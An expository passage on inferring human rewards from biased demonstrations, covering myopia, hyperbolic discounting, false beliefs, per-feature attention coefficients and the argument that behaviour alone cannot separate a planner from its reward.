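Their experiments tested realistic errors in three gridworlds. A demonstrator could head for a goal with an unknown reward above 1 or stop at a nearer waypoint that gave a reward of 1. Lava cells trapped any demonstrator that entered them, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated demonstrators were myopic. Others underestimated how often moves go wrong, a bias psychologists call the illusion of control, and so took the dangerous route to the goal too readily. In all three grids, the error in the inferred reward grew smoothly with the divergence between model and behaviour, and small divergences led to small errors.

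Hong and colleagues saw the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The unknown was the position of the pad. One group of simulated players misjudged how much power the engines needed, and another was still learning to play.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the game. Most failed to compensate for gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumes near-optimal play would infer that the landing pad was closer to the middle than it was. They trained a network to imitate the ten players and treated it as the true human policy. They mixed this policy with a near-optimal one in varying proportions and used the mixture as the observer's model. The error in the inferred pad position shrank as the share of the human policy increased.

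The result was encouraging, but the design of the test favoured it. Each step of the mixture brings the model closer to the imitation network in every state, and at the last step the two match exactly. A researcher who improves a model of people by hand may instead correct one bias and leave others that this bias had been offsetting. The task also had only one unknown number, and the network pooled data from ten people, who may have erred in different ways.

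### When the observer knows the bias

Researchers also tried to put specific errors into the likelihood. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman modeled agents that could hold false beliefs and could discount future rewards in a way that makes them change their minds.

Hyperbolic discounting can change which prize a person prefers as the prizes get closer. Suppose she values a prize at its size divided by $1 + 2d$, where $d$ is the number of steps until she gets it. At the fork, the near prize of 1 is worth $1/3 \approx 0.33$ and the far prize of 2.5 is worth $2.5/9 \approx 0.28$, so she tends to take the near one. If she chooses ten steps earlier, the values are 0.043 and 0.086, so she tends to choose the far one. With a constant discount factor, the extra ten steps would multiply both values by the same amount,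 so the larger one would stay larger. No combination of prize sizes and a constant discount factor fits both of her choices, so the Boltzmann-rational observer has to treat one of them as noise.

An observer who uses the right formula can infer the size of the far prize from either choice. The observer can also account for false beliefs. If a person walks to a café that closed last week, her walk is evidence that she likes the café, provided that the observer computes her Q-values from what she believed. If the observer computes them from the true state of the street, her walk looks like an error or a sign that she likes walking.

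In their 2021 paper, *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference*, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan described biases as changes to the Bellman equation. According to Hong and colleagues, Chan, Critch and Dragan showed that an observer who knows the type of irrationality can learn more about the reward from a biased person than from an optimal one.

For example, suppose the far prize in the fork is either 2 or 4. A perfect planner with a discount of 0.9 values it at 1.31 or 2.62, both above the 0.90 of the near prize, so she goes far either way and the observer learns nothing. A perfect but myopic planner with a discount of 0.7 values it at 0.48 or 0.96, against 0.70 for the near prize. She goes near if the far prize is 2 and far if it is 4, so a single choice reveals its value. An observer who mistakes her for the patient planner misses this information and will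 underestimate the far prize when she goes near.

An observer who does not know the bias might be able to learn it. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), using demonstrations from many similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge.

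### Things people do not attend to

Recent work on human teachers looks at a more ordinary kind of error. A person who shows a robot how to carry a knife through a kitchen may keep it away from the stove on every trial and forget about the people standing nearby. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, model this by giving every feature of a trajectory its own rationality coefficient:

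$$P(\xi \mid w) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\, \phi_l(\xi)\Big)$$

Here $\phi_l(\xi)$ is the amount of feature $l$ along the trajectory $\xi$, such as its distance from the stove, and $w_l$ is how much the person cares about that feature. If $\beta_l = 0$, she ignores the feature while teaching, however much it matters to her.

Only the product $\beta_l w_l$ affects the demonstrator's behaviour, so a person who cares about bystanders but forgot them gives the same demonstrations as one who does not care. An observer who uses the ordinary model, which has a single $\beta$, interprets every lapse of attention as indifference. Confusing a single overall $\beta$ with the scale of the reward does not change the best policy. However, confusing $\beta_l$ with $w_l$ changes the trade-off between features, and the robot may carry the knife past somebody's face.

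Merker and colleagues use evidence from outside the likelihood. A method from their earlier work looks for features that vary suspiciously across the demonstrations, and a language model judges which features are irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, sets the weights of irrelevant ones near zero, and discards its beliefs about features the person seems to have neglected. To learn about the neglected features, it asks her to compare pairs of trajectories and tells her which features to attend to.

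In simulations with a robot arm, the corrected prior beat the standard method of choosing comparisons by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. The simulated teachers followed the model with a coefficient per feature, so this result shows how much the method helps when the model is right. The user study better tests whether people resemble the model. Merker and colleagues report that the corrected prior and the explanations each significantly improved the inferred reward, and that each made the other more effective. People therefore seem to neglect features in roughly the way the method assumes, though the study compared ways of asking questions and did not test the exponential form.

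Records of everyday behaviour, such as the taxi trips Zheng and colleagues used, can show how well a model predicts what people do. They seldom show how accurate the inferred reward is, because nobody knows the true one.

### Can behaviour separate reward from error?

An observer who learns the bias and the reward together faces a deeper problem. Call the person's way of choosing her *planner*, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The observer sees only the policy. A walker who mostly steps right in the corridor fits all of these descriptions:

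| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Mostly takes the action that leads to the most reward | Positive in cell 5 |
| Mostly takes the action that leads to the least reward | Negative in cell 5 |
| Mostly steps right whatever the reward is | Anything |

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made this argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Their main claim is that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the shortest explanation need not be the true one. A program for the second row is the program for the first with two minus signs added, so it is hardly longer. The third row needs only a description of the policy. The policy can be computed from the true planner and the true reward, so describing it takes at most a few more symbols than describing that planner and reward.

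Recording the walker in more environments rules out some rival explanations of her behaviour. If a door opens from cell 1 to cell 5 and she turns round to use it, a planner that always steps right no longer fits. But a planner with the goal of being in cell 5 built in predicts her behaviour in every environment, whatever the reward, and this account is as short as the true one. The account in which she minimises the negated reward also fits every environment, because the two minus signs cancel.

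The usual response is to make an assumption about planners that is as weak as possible. Skalse and Abate prove that if people take their best actions most often in every state, and the observer has the right discount factor and transition probabilities, a Boltzmann-rational fit finds the policies that are optimal for their reward, even when the softmax is wrong about their behavior in other ways. The assumption about best actions excludes the walker who seeks the least reward, since she takes her worst actions most often. The recordings cannot confirm this assumption, although most of us would accept it for a walker in a corridor.

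Another response is to watch people pursue a reward the observer already knows. If somebody pays the walker to reach cell 1 and she goes there, the observer can rule out that she seeks the least reward. Ghosal and colleagues estimated $\beta$ this way, and the same method could reveal other biases. It would have the same weakness, since someone who is careful in a paid experiment may be careless at home.

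The demonstrator's answers to questions are a third source of evidence, but they are behaviour too. To learn from them, the observer needs a model of how what she says depends on what she wants, and that model can be wrong in the same ways as a model of her demonstrations. Merker and colleagues still model the comparisons they collect with a softmax, and their method relies on a language model's judgement of what matters in a kitchen.

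The difficulty is practical as well as philosophical, as the hyperbolic discounter shows. Ten steps before the fork, she prefers the far prize, but when she arrives she prefers the near one. If the early choice expresses her preference, the later one is a mistake, and a machine that helps her should go to the far prize. If she simply cares more about the present, the machine should go to the near one. From a good enough record of her choices, we can infer her discount function and predict what she will do at every distance, but both interpretations fit the same choices, so the record can't determine which prize the machine should choose.
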